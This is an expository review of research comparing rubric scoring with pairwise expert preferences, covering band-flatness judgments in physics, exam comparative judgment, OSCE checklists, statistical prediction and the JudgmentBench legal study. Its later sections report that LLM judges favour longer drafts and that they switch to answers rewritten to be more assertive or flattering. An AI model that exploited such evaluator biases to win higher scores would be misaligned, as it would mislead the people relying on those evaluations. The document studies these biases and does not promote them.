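The clearest test of this kind comes from physics. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' choices with a formula for finding "flat bands". A band diagram shows how the energies electrons can have in a crystal vary with their momentum. In a flat band, the energy hardly changes. Flat bands close to the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states, can lead to magnetism or unusual superconductivity.

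The formula uses only bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level along at least half of the path shown in the diagram. The crystal's score is the smallest difference between any such band's highest and lowest energy in that range. A lower score means a flatter band. If no band qualifies, the crystal ranks last.

Ten researchers trained in materials science or condensed-matter physics judged the same 200 pairs of crystals from their band diagrams. The majority agreed with the formula on 83% of the pairs where neither the vote nor the formula was tied. The disagreements could have been mistakes, so the team checked whether the experts disagreed with the formula on the same pairs or on different ones.

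Suppose one expert departs from the formula on a fraction $e_1$ of pairs and another on a fraction $e_2$, and that each does so independently. Since every pair has only two options, the experts disagree with each other when exactly one of them departs from the formula:

$$P(\text{disagree})=e_1(1-e_2)+e_2(1-e_1)$$

If two experts independently depart from the formula on 21% of pairs each, they should disagree on 0.21 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.79, or 33%, of pairs. If they always depart on the same pairs, because they share a criterion that the formula lacks, they should never disagree. Of the 45 possible pairings of the ten experts, 44 disagreed less often than the equation predicts.

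That count doesn't establish a shared criterion, because some comparisons are harder than others. If experts never departed from the formula on easy comparisons, departed on 42% of hard ones, and saw equal numbers of each, they would still depart on 21% overall. But they would disagree with each other on 49% of the hard comparisons and none of the easy ones, which averages 24% instead of 33%, even though their errors are independent.

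Okabe and colleagues therefore grouped the comparisons by how far apart the formula placed the two crystals, and made a separate prediction for each group. They also simulated experts who found some comparisons difficult but shared no criterion. In these simulations, difficulty could make an expert guess but could not make most experts favour the crystal that the formula ranked lower.

| Measure | Ten experts | Simulated experts with no shared criterion |
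|---|---|---|
| Pairings that disagreed less than predicted | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 in 4–9% of simulations |
| Average gap between predicted and actual disagreement | 7.5 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| Comparisons with a large majority against the formula | 6 | 0.48 expected |

The size of the gap is the stronger evidence. None of the 400 simulations produced a gap as large as the real one, and none produced more than four comparisons in which a large majority went against the formula.

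In a second check, the team used a separate set of 3,504 votes, 21% of which went against the formula. They fitted a Bradley–Terry-style model to the votes and estimated that about 5% (95% interval 1% to 9%) recorded the opposite of what the expert's own criterion favoured, for example through a lapse of attention. Even if all of these reversed votes went against the formula, they would explain only about 5 of the 21 percentage points.

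To test the method, the team deliberately reversed known shares of another set of labels. The method estimated 3.5% when the true share was 5%, and 28% when it was 20%, so its 5% estimate for the experts' votes is approximate. That estimate also covers only votes that conflict with the general pattern. If all the experts made the same mistake, the model would learn it as part of their preference.

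### How much of this was tacit knowledge?

Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts used a criterion "they can apply but cannot write down". Their evidence that the experts could apply the criterion is stronger than their evidence that the experts could not write it down, because they asked which band was flatter but never asked the experts to define flatness or write a rubric. A single number did not fully account for the experts' choices, but a rubric with several criteria might have captured much of what it missed.

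The team could also describe part of the hidden criterion afterwards. The formula rejects a band that is flat along less than half of the path, but in their preferences the experts gave credit for shorter flat stretches. The researchers say that the experts considered how much of a band was flat, how well separated it was from other bands and how close it lay to the Fermi level. They say each factor is easy to state and the tacit part is how experts weigh the factors case by case. This is close to Polanyi's point about combining parts, but the study did not test whether fixed weights would have worked nearly as well.

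The experts had part of the criterion in writing before they began. For the 3,504 votes, the instructions defined "flatter" as having a wider flat region near the Fermi level, ideally isolated from other bands. The formula ignores isolation and accounts for width only through the halfway cutoff. The experts who judged the 200 pairs also had written guidance. Some of their shared disagreement with the formula may have come from following the same instructions.

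A language model's answers make this explanation more plausible. The team gave GPT-5.4 the same images, question and guidance for the 200 pairs, but told it nothing about the formula. The expert majority disagreed with the formula on 27 of the pairs where the model gave a consistent answer, and the model agreed with the experts on 25 of those 27. Whatever the experts noticed, a general-purpose model could pick up most of it from the diagrams and a few sentences of text.

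An earlier study, *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), found a similar mixture in drug design. The researchers asked 35 chemists at Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules, and trained a model on more than 5,000 answers. The model's scores did not closely match any of the standard measures that chemists compute for a molecule, so the choices contained information that those measures lacked. The researchers then used the model to find which chemical fragments the chemists tended to favour or avoid, which turned some of that intuition into statements a chemist could check. As in the materials study, they compared the chemists' preferences with existing formulas, not with criteria the chemists had written. *JudgmentBench* compares rubrics and preferences more directly, using legal work.

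Agreement among experts also doesn't prove that their shared criterion is good. Ten physicists who learned to read band diagrams from similar textbooks might share a taste for a certain visual pattern, or a habit of overlooking something. Either would make them all disagree with the formula, just as shared knowledge would. To tell these explanations apart, we need an outcome that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions, such as a measured property of the material. Psychologists who tested experts and simple formulas against such outcomes in other fields often found that the formulas predicted them at least as well as the experts did.

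Okabe and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind. Their model trained on expert preferences gave high ranks to two known compounds that the formula rejects. One of them, KCo₂As₂, has unusual magnetic behaviour that other physicists have attributed to a flat band. But these are two selected examples, and nobody has yet made or measured the new materials that the team proposes. Another result favours the formula: a team member judged pairs of computer-generated crystals without knowing their origin. In 176 of the choices, only one of the two crystals had a band that met the formula's cutoff, and the rater chose that crystal 170 times.

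## What did exam boards, medical schools and psychologists find before language models?

Assessment researchers have long compared marking against criteria with choosing between pairs of scripts. In England, one examiner usually marks each essay in a national school exam, using a mark scheme that describes several levels of performance for each quality. Another examiner might give the same essay a different mark. To address this, the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed in *Let's stop marking exams* (2004) that exam boards replace marking with comparative judgment, in which examiners choose the better of two scripts and many examiners' choices decide each script's score.

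*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) examines the two main arguments for this method. One is that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one at a time. An examiner who is harsh about everything can still put scripts in the right order. The other is that examiners who compare whole scripts can use their own sense of quality, whereas examiners who follow a rubric have to apply its author's sense of quality. Pollitt asked what better evidence of validity there could be than many judges agreeing on which piece of work is more creative.

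The psychological argument for pairwise comparison has less support than its advocates suggest. They often cite the experimental psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal" and used his research to argue that exams should contain only questions that examiners can mark objectively. Thurstone, who developed the mathematics, worked with things people could judge almost at a glance, such as handwriting samples. An examiner comparing two long essays must remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard of a good essay.

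### What the reliability figures measure

Advocates also point to high reliability. In an overview of 16 comparative judgment exercises from 1998 to 2015, Steedle and Ferrara found values from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Examiners who mark essays with rubrics usually achieve lower figures. But the comparative judgment figures are for scale separation reliability (SSR), which is not the same as agreement between two markers.

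The Bradley–Terry model gives each script a score and a standard error, which shows how uncertain the score is. SSR estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences between scripts:

$$SSR=\frac{SD^2-MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If the variance is 4 and $MSE$ is 0.5, SSR is (4 − 0.5)/4, or 0.875. Collecting four times as many comparisons would halve the standard errors, which would cut $MSE$ to about 0.125 and raise SSR to about 0.97, even if the judges were no more consistent.

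A correlation between two markers usually describes marks that each person gave alone, whereas SSR describes a ranking that pools many judgments. Averaging makes rubric marks more reliable too. If one marker's reliability is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ markers:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r=0.6$, four markers would reach a reliability of 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. Comparing an SSR of 0.86 with a single marker's 0.6 could therefore make comparative judgment look more reliable even if the whole difference comes from using more judgments.

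A split-half test is easier to interpret. Researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices separately, and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated SSR and split-half correlations for 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. In one study with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 but the two groups' scores correlated at only 0.26.

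The split-half figure is too low because each group supplies only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula raises it from 0.79 to 0.88, which removes most of the gap, although Kinnear and colleagues note that the formula's rationale applies to tests made up of separate items. They conclude that SSR is a usable guide to agreement between groups of judges if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. SSR is less trustworthy when software uses earlier results to choose each pair, because this inflates it. Among studies with similar numbers of comparisons per item, SSR averaged 0.92 in those using this adaptive method and 0.85 in the others.

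High reliability also requires many comparisons. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and estimated that each script must appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. At 30 comparisons per script, 1,000 scripts would require 15,000 comparisons, since each comparison involves two scripts.

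### What teachers and students rewarded

Judges can produce a reliable ranking while responding to the wrong qualities in the work. *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment* (McMahon and Jones, 2015) examined what judges respond to, using 154 reports on a chemistry experiment by pupils aged 14 and 15 at an Irish school. Five teachers made 1,550 comparisons, each time choosing the report that showed greater scientific understanding. Two of them also marked all the reports with a 31-point rubric.

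The marks and the comparison scores correlated at 0.72. They differed mainly because three of the test's four questions asked for short factual answers, while the other asked for a more open account of the experiment. Marks on the open question alone explained 52% of the variation in the comparison scores, and all four questions together explained 60%. Three pupils earned moderate to high marks, mostly on the short questions, but came low in the ranking. One had left the open question blank, and another seemed to have written up the wrong experiment.

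McMahon and Jones conclude that comparison favoured scientific understanding and marking favoured factual recall. But the teachers had been told to look for understanding when comparing, and a rubric could have given more points to the open question. Even so, reweighting might not have removed the whole difference. The ranking's SSR was 0.87, which implies that about 13% of the variation was noise. Since the question marks explained 60%, about 27% remains. Some of that must come from errors in the marks, but some may reflect qualities that the teachers noticed and the rubric did not credit. The two markers had also taken part in the comparisons, which may have made the two methods' results more alike.

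The comparisons took about 14 hours, while marking took about 3. Marking every report twice would have taken 6.

In a follow-up, 37 pupils made their own comparisons. Their ranking correlated at 0.74 with the teachers', but two of the factual questions influenced the pupils' ranking as much as the open question did. The pupils' ranking had an SSR of 0.89, slightly higher than the teachers', so high reliability does not show that judges are applying an expert's priorities.

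Comparison may still be easier than using a rubric for judges without much expertise. In *Peer overmarking and insufficient diagnosticity*, Van Meenen, Coertjens and colleagues asked second-year medical students in Belgium to assess each other's one-page essays on air pollutants. One year's students rated the essays on nine criteria. The next year's students read the same criteria and then compared essays in pairs. The university teacher marked 84 essays from each year for reference.

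When students rated the essays, their marks correlated at only 0.26 with the teacher's. They gave about 85% of the essays one of the top three marks and failed to identify any of the three essays the teacher considered substandard. When students compared essays, the correlation was 0.61, and all three substandard essays in that year's sample received low marks. Students who are reluctant to criticize one another can give everyone full marks on a rubric, but in a comparison they have to pick the better essay.

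The criteria were available in both years, so this result supports using them differently, not discarding them. It could also have other explanations, because the students and essays changed between years, and each essay received about 5 ratings in the first year but appeared in about 11 comparisons in the second.

Experienced judges seem to compare texts using criteria they already know. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut asked 27 judges what they had focused on when comparing texts by Austrian pupils learning English. Eight of them later thought aloud while comparing more texts. The judges mostly considered qualities the test was meant to assess, and most followed a process similar to ordinary marking. However, 18 of the 27 had already trained as markers for that exam, and earlier research had found some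 judges influenced by irrelevant features such as handwriting.

### Better judgments or just more of them?

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), a study by the exam provider Cambridge, helps separate the benefit of comparing essays from the benefit of using several judges. Fifteen experienced examiners tried three alternatives to ordinary marking, each on a different set of 150 essays from the GCSE English exam, which students in England usually take at 16.

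The three alternatives were pairwise comparison, ranking packs of ten essays, and a simplified rubric called "levels-only" marking. In levels-only marking, examiners chose a level from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, but did not choose an exact mark within each level. The researchers checked the results by correlating them with each student's mark on a similar essay in another exam paper.

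| Method | Times examiners judged each essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 22 | 0.61–0.73 (from other studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 23 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairs | 4 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | About 19 | 85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

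Three levels-only markers together took about as long as one ordinary marker and predicted performance on the second essay significantly better. Pairwise comparison did slightly better than the three markers but took nearly four times as many hours. These results don't establish which method is the most accurate, because the differences between the three alternatives were not statistically significant and the reliability figures are on different scales. They do suggest that much of comparative judgment's advantage comes from pooling opinions, which can be done in less time with a short rubric.

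Examiners had marked the second essay with the ordinary rubric, which might have favoured methods of scoring the first essay that resembled the rubric. But when the researchers scored the second essay by pairwise comparison, the first essay's comparison scores predicted the second essay's scores no better.

Exam boards still mostly use marking rather than comparative judgement. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), from AQA, another English exam board, concludes that the method is too expensive to replace marking on a large scale and could make it harder for students to appeal. AQA still uses comparisons in research, and used them to confirm that the grade boundaries in two rounds of a GCSE English exam represented similar standards.

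### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

Medical schools have had a related argument about how to score the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations, doing a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may use a checklist of actions, which is a rubric, or give a single global rating. A global rating is holistic but not a pairwise preference, because the examiner rates each candidate on a fixed scale without comparing them with others. Research on OSCEs therefore helps show what is lost when examiners judge separate items, but not whether comparing candidates would help.

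The best-known criticism of checklists comes from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. In their study, 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors interviewed actors playing psychiatric patients. The practising doctors received the highest global ratings but scored significantly lower on the checklists than the trainees and students.

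Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, offer a likely explanation. Checklists reward the thoroughness expected of a beginner, so a novice who asks every standard question collects many points. An experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis with fewer questions and lose points for the ones left out.

But the practising doctors in the 1999 study did not diagnose the patients significantly more accurately than the students. The examiners who rated them highly may have recognized real skill or responded to a more confident manner. The study included too few doctors and cases to tell which.

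Later results are more favorable to checklists. When researchers tested internal medicine trainees at 27 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with each year of training at 13 of them. The ratings rose without the checklist scores at only one station. But all the candidates were in their first four years of specialist training, so the study could not detect a checklist penalty that appears only after many years of practice. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 doctors performing heart scans, also found that both measures separated levels of expertise. Its checklist, which scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, was more reliable than its ratings.

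A systematic review of 45 simulation studies found that checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76, so candidates who did well on one usually did well on the other. Examiners watching the same performance agreed about equally with either method, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Candidates' results were more consistent from one station to the next with global ratings, at 0.80 against 0.69. Global ratings may capture a general clinical ability that separate checklists miss, or examiners at every station may be responding to a candidate's confident manner.

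Checklists can also produce more disagreement than their wording suggests. Dankbaar and colleagues had eight examiners rate videos of 22 trainee doctors treating simulated emergencies. Agreement on whether the doctors had taken the listed actions correctly was 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the global rating. They estimated that a reliable result would require 13 examiners with the checklist but 4 with the global rating. The examiners came from different specialties and disagreed about which items were relevant.

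The cases may explain some of this poor agreement. The full group of trainees met more than 90% of the checklist items in both emergencies on the videos. When nearly everyone does what the checklist requires, small disagreements between examiners have a large effect on how the trainees rank. A more demanding checklist might have produced better agreement.

### When simple formulas beat experts

Psychologists have the strongest evidence in favour of explicit criteria, because they studied predictions that later proved right or wrong. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after prison. In almost every study, a statistical rule for combining the evidence predicted at least as well as experts who weighed the evidence in their heads.

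William Grove and colleagues reached a similar result in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Mechanical methods were clearly more accurate than experts in 63 studies, about equally accurate in 65, and clearly less accurate in 8. Their average advantage was modest, at about 10%. It remained when the experts had more experience, and it was larger when they had information from an interview.

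Those rules often used weights that researchers had fitted to past outcomes, but someone writing a rubric usually has no outcomes to fit weights to. Robyn Dawes addressed this problem in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) by comparing people's predictions with sums that weighted every factor equally, after putting the factors on a common scale. In one study, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten pieces of information.

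| Method | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.33 |
| Formula fitted to each judge's own predictions (average) | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to actual grades, tested on new cases | 0.57 |

In the second row, a formula that imitated a judge predicted better than the judge did, because it applied the same policy to every student and left out the judge's inconsistencies. The weights a statistician infers from an expert's preferences may therefore be more useful than the preferences themselves.

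The success of equal weights supports rubrics more directly. Dawes argued that people are good at selecting the factors that matter and knowing whether each one helps or hurts, but poor at combining them. With a rubric, experts choose the factors and a formula combines them. These studies suggest that a sum can predict better than an expert's overall judgment, though Sadler may be right that a teacher's judgment of an essay is not a sum of its parts.

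The comparison has limits even where outcomes are available. Most of the factors in the Illinois study were already numbers, such as test scores, but a marker has to interpret many rubric criteria before counting them. A formula also leaves out anything not on its list. Meehl gave the example of a rule that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, which an observer should override if the man has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted such exceptions but warned that experts tend to see too many of them.

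### Work with no outcome to check

These results do not settle how to judge an essay or a chatbot's explanation, because there may be no later event that shows who was right. Researchers can check a formula's prediction and an admissions tutor's against the grades a student goes on to get, but if a rubric ranks two essays differently from an experienced teacher, the usual way to decide is to ask more teachers. If "better" means what teachers judge to be better overall, a rubric that gives a different result is wrong by definition. If it doesn't, the teachers may agree only because they share a bias, as the materials scientists might have.

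The education studies described here all have this problem, because they tested rankings against marks from teachers or examiners. A high correlation shows that the two methods measure much the same thing. If the correlation is low, either method could be at fault.

Some work falls between these cases. Researchers can check whether a patient recovered after following a doctor's advice, but they have to ask people whether the advice was tactful. Even a measurable outcome can cover only part of what experts value. The Illinois grades, for example, did not show which students would become good psychologists.

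A later panel of experts can still provide a partial test of an earlier panel's judgments if it knows more. Dawes described a case at the University of Oregon, where an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the same students after teaching them. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the standing of the student's previous college predicted the faculty ratings better, with a correlation of 0.48. The committee's correlation was lower partly because it had admitted only applicants it rated highly, which narrowed the range of its ratings.

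## Which method orders work better when both are tried on the same material?

When rubric marks and comparisons rank the same essays differently, there is usually no later outcome to show which ranking is right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *JudgmentBench* by using legal documents whose order of quality they had set in advance. Practising lawyers scored some of the documents with rubrics and compared others in pairs, and the researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

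### How the lawyers judged the drafts

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large American law firms. Sixteen involve transactions, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The other 14 involve litigation, such as preparing questions for a first interview with a client who is being sued. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. The rubrics contain 2 to 26 criteria and deduct points for faults such as irrelevant material and invented facts.

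Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the documents. For each task, they told it to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on all of six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance). This avoided defining quality by either method they were testing. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences between the documents were realistic for drafts by associates, the lawyers who work under a firm's partners.

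The team deliberately kept the differences in quality between drafts small. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent draft to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good draft to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Some other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, produced agreement of up to 90%, but they might have made the comparisons too easy.

The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from one task to the next, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, or about 17 scores per level and 17 preferences per pair of levels on each task.

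| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate (how often a single judgment favoured the higher level) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences did better on both measures of accuracy. Their advantage had a 95% interval of 0.49 to 1.02 for the correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for the win rate.

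Comparison was also faster, partly because each draft appeared in two of the three comparisons, so the lawyer had already read both drafts by the third one. Yang and colleagues add that lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts, such as favouring the longer draft.

### Why the two measures look so different

The correlation describes pooled judgments. For each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the preferences into one score per level. They then compared the resulting rankings with the intended order. With three levels and no ties, the rank correlation is:

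$$\rho=1-\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2+d_3^2}{4}$$

Each $d$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. The correct order gives 1, swapping good and excellent gives 1 − (0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and reversing the order gives −1. Random orders average 0. The pooled preferences therefore put the levels in almost the right order on most tasks, while the pooled rubric scores did only slightly better than chance.

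The win rate is the share of individual judgments that are correct. A preference is correct if the lawyer chose the draft from the higher level. A pair of rubric scores is correct if that draft received the higher score, and a tie counts as half. Guessing would give 50%, so the lawyers' 67% is much less impressive than a reader might expect from a correlation of 0.908.

Pooling explains how the same preferences can produce both figures. Suppose each of 17 lawyers has a 67% chance of choosing the better draft, and none of them influences another. The chance that at least nine choose it is:

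$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.67^{k}\,0.33^{17-k}\approx 0.93$$

With a 54% chance instead of 67%, the same calculation gives about 63%. The actual results were similar. Pooled preferences put the higher level first in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the two levels compared, while pooled rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%.

The assumption of independence also looks reasonable. Two independent lawyers who are each right 67% of the time should agree 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, they agreed 55% of the time, although they usually saw different drafts.

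A pooled correlation therefore depends on both how many people judged and how accurately they judged. Lawyers who took longer than the median had a 70.8% win rate for preferences, higher than the whole group's. But their pooled correlation was only 0.720, probably because they supplied half of the judgments.

Pooling judgments removes random errors, but not errors that all the judgments share. If a rubric gives intermediate drafts as many points as excellent ones on average, collecting more scores won't separate them. In Walland and Benton's study of school essays, much of the benefit of comparison seemed to come from using several judges. That can't explain the difference here, because both methods pooled about the same number of judgments.

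The relevant figure depends on how the judgments are used. A developer ranking models from thousands of judgments can expect to benefit from pooling them, but a partner who asks one colleague which of two drafts is better should expect something closer to the win rate.

Neither method was likely to reach a 100% win rate, because the labels record the quality the researchers asked the model to aim for. Some drafts meant to be "good" may be better than some meant to be "excellent".

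### Did the lawyers just prefer longer drafts?

The draft from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer draft would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Excellent drafts were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

The lawyers did more than count words, since they chose the higher-level draft only 67% of the time. They also chose it about as often in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%). But they may still have had a length bias, meaning that they favoured an answer because it was longer and not because of what the extra words contributed.

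To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed which draft was longer. They kept the excellent draft and had Claude rewrite the other one to a new length:

$$T=2w_E-w_B$$

Here $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent draft and $w_B$ is the number in the original weaker draft. If the excellent draft had 2,000 words and the original intermediate draft had 1,000, the new intermediate draft would have about 3,000. It would be about 1,000 words longer than the excellent draft instead of 1,000 words shorter. The prompt still specified the lower level of quality.

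| Pair | Comparisons | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the change, the lawyers preferred the supposedly weaker draft more often than the excellent one. The overall fall was 26.7 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1, but even the low end would be a substantial effect.

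The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent draft by an amount $L$, that being shorter now hurt it by the same amount, and that all the other differences between the drafts still helped it by $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L$ = (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 points. The excellent drafts originally had an advantage of 20.3 points over an even split, so $Q$ is the remaining 7.0 points. In this model, length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage, with a wide interval of about 44% to 94%.

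Some of this 66% of the advantage may reflect better content rather than bias. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and a client would want the lawyer to reward that. In the model, $L$ includes such improvements because they came with the extra words.

The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the weaker drafts. If the longer versions contained better analysis, and this alone caused 10 points of the fall, length would account for (26.7 − 10)/2, or about 8 points, of the original advantage, and quality for the other 12. If the extra words were padding that made the drafts worse, the effect of length would be more than 13 points, because the lawyers would have preferred these drafts despite their lower quality.

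The model also predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent draft 57% of the time if both drafts were the same length. That is close to the 54% win rate for rubric scores, which suggests that length may explain much of comparison's advantage in single judgments. But the two figures come from different sets of judgments, and longer drafts may earn more rubric points too. The researchers did not have lawyers score the lengthened drafts with the rubrics, so it is unclear whether the added length would have affected rubric scores less.

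Length adjustments like HealthBench Professional's face the same difficulty, because they can remove credit for useful detail along with credit for padding.

### Why the rubrics hardly separated the levels

Length can help explain why preferences did well, but not why the rubrics did so badly. One reason is that most of the criteria did not distinguish the drafts. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that excellent and intermediate drafts received on the same positive criterion, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent draft received more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%.

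Drafts are likely to tie on a criterion that only requires them to mention something. For example, all three drafts may name the correct form for a company to file, even if one explains the choice much better.

The total scores still varied widely, so the drafts had not all reached the top of the scale. Some of this variation came from the lawyers. When several lawyers scored the same draft, their scores were only moderately reliable (0.442).

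Penalties made little difference. When the researchers recalculated the lawyers' scores without any penalties, the share of tasks where the excellent level scored above the intermediate one rose only from 57% to 63%. The share where excellent scored above good stayed at 53%.

The rubrics may also have measured something other than the quality being varied. To check this, the researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt. Most of these concerned completeness, so a draft with better judgment or more nuance may have had few chances to earn extra points.

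Results also differed by type of work. The pooled rubric scores correlated with the intended order at 0.43 on litigation tasks and −0.09 on transactions, while preferences correlated at 0.96 and 0.86. Better rubrics might therefore have narrowed the gap, especially for transactions. Yang and colleagues tested only the rubrics that Harvey supplied, so their results don't show that every rubric would order these drafts poorly.

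### Senior lawyers and language models

The advantage of comparison was smallest among the most experienced lawyers, whereas it should have been largest among them if comparison worked better because it captured tacit knowledge.

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Win rate, preferences | Win rate, rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
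| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that comparison may help less experienced lawyers by making the task easier. They don't rule out a role for tacit knowledge, but this pattern gives little support for it.

The most senior lawyers' low win rates may mean that they were less impressed by long drafts, or that they had good reasons to disagree with the intended order. With only seven lawyers in the group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

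The researchers repeated the test with eight LLM judges. All eight had a higher win rate when comparing drafts than when applying the rubrics. Five of them are shown here with the lawyers.

| Judge | Win rate, preferences | Win rate, rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
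| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Most of these models have higher win rates than the lawyers, but this could reflect a strong preference for length rather than better judgment. A judge that always chose the longer draft would have a win rate of 99.3%.

Some evidence supports this. The researchers tried to predict each judge's choices from surface features, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The three judges' win rates rank in the same order. Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat the models' win rates as a measure of legal judgment.

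With the rubrics, four of the five models gave the higher-level draft the lower score more often than not. For GPT-5.4, the deductions caused this. Average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate drafts to 10.3 for excellent ones, but average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0. The judge had to deduct points for every instance of a fault, and a longer draft has more places to find one. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 put the excellent level above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. A rubric can therefore favour shorter answers if it counts faults without allowing for length.

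Yang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to test drafts that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. Its win rate was 58% for preferences and 45% for rubric scores, so the advantage of preferences did not depend on all six qualities improving together, at least for this judge.

### When separate scores are more reliable

In JudgmentBench, a judge who favored longer drafts would usually pick the one the researchers considered better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the worse answer has an appealing but irrelevant feature.

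In one experiment, an LLM judge first chose between two chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the rejected answer to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. When the judge compared the answers again, it switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When it instead scored each answer separately on a 1-to-7 scale, the order changed in only 9%.

These scores were overall ratings, so the experiment tested separate scoring in general, not rubrics. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and newer models may be harder to distract.

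Separate scores may also change order less often simply because they are less sensitive. If two answers get different scores only when they differ a great deal, a small change in either style or quality will rarely matter. Tripathi and colleagues addressed this with a second set of tasks, where a program could check whether an answer followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

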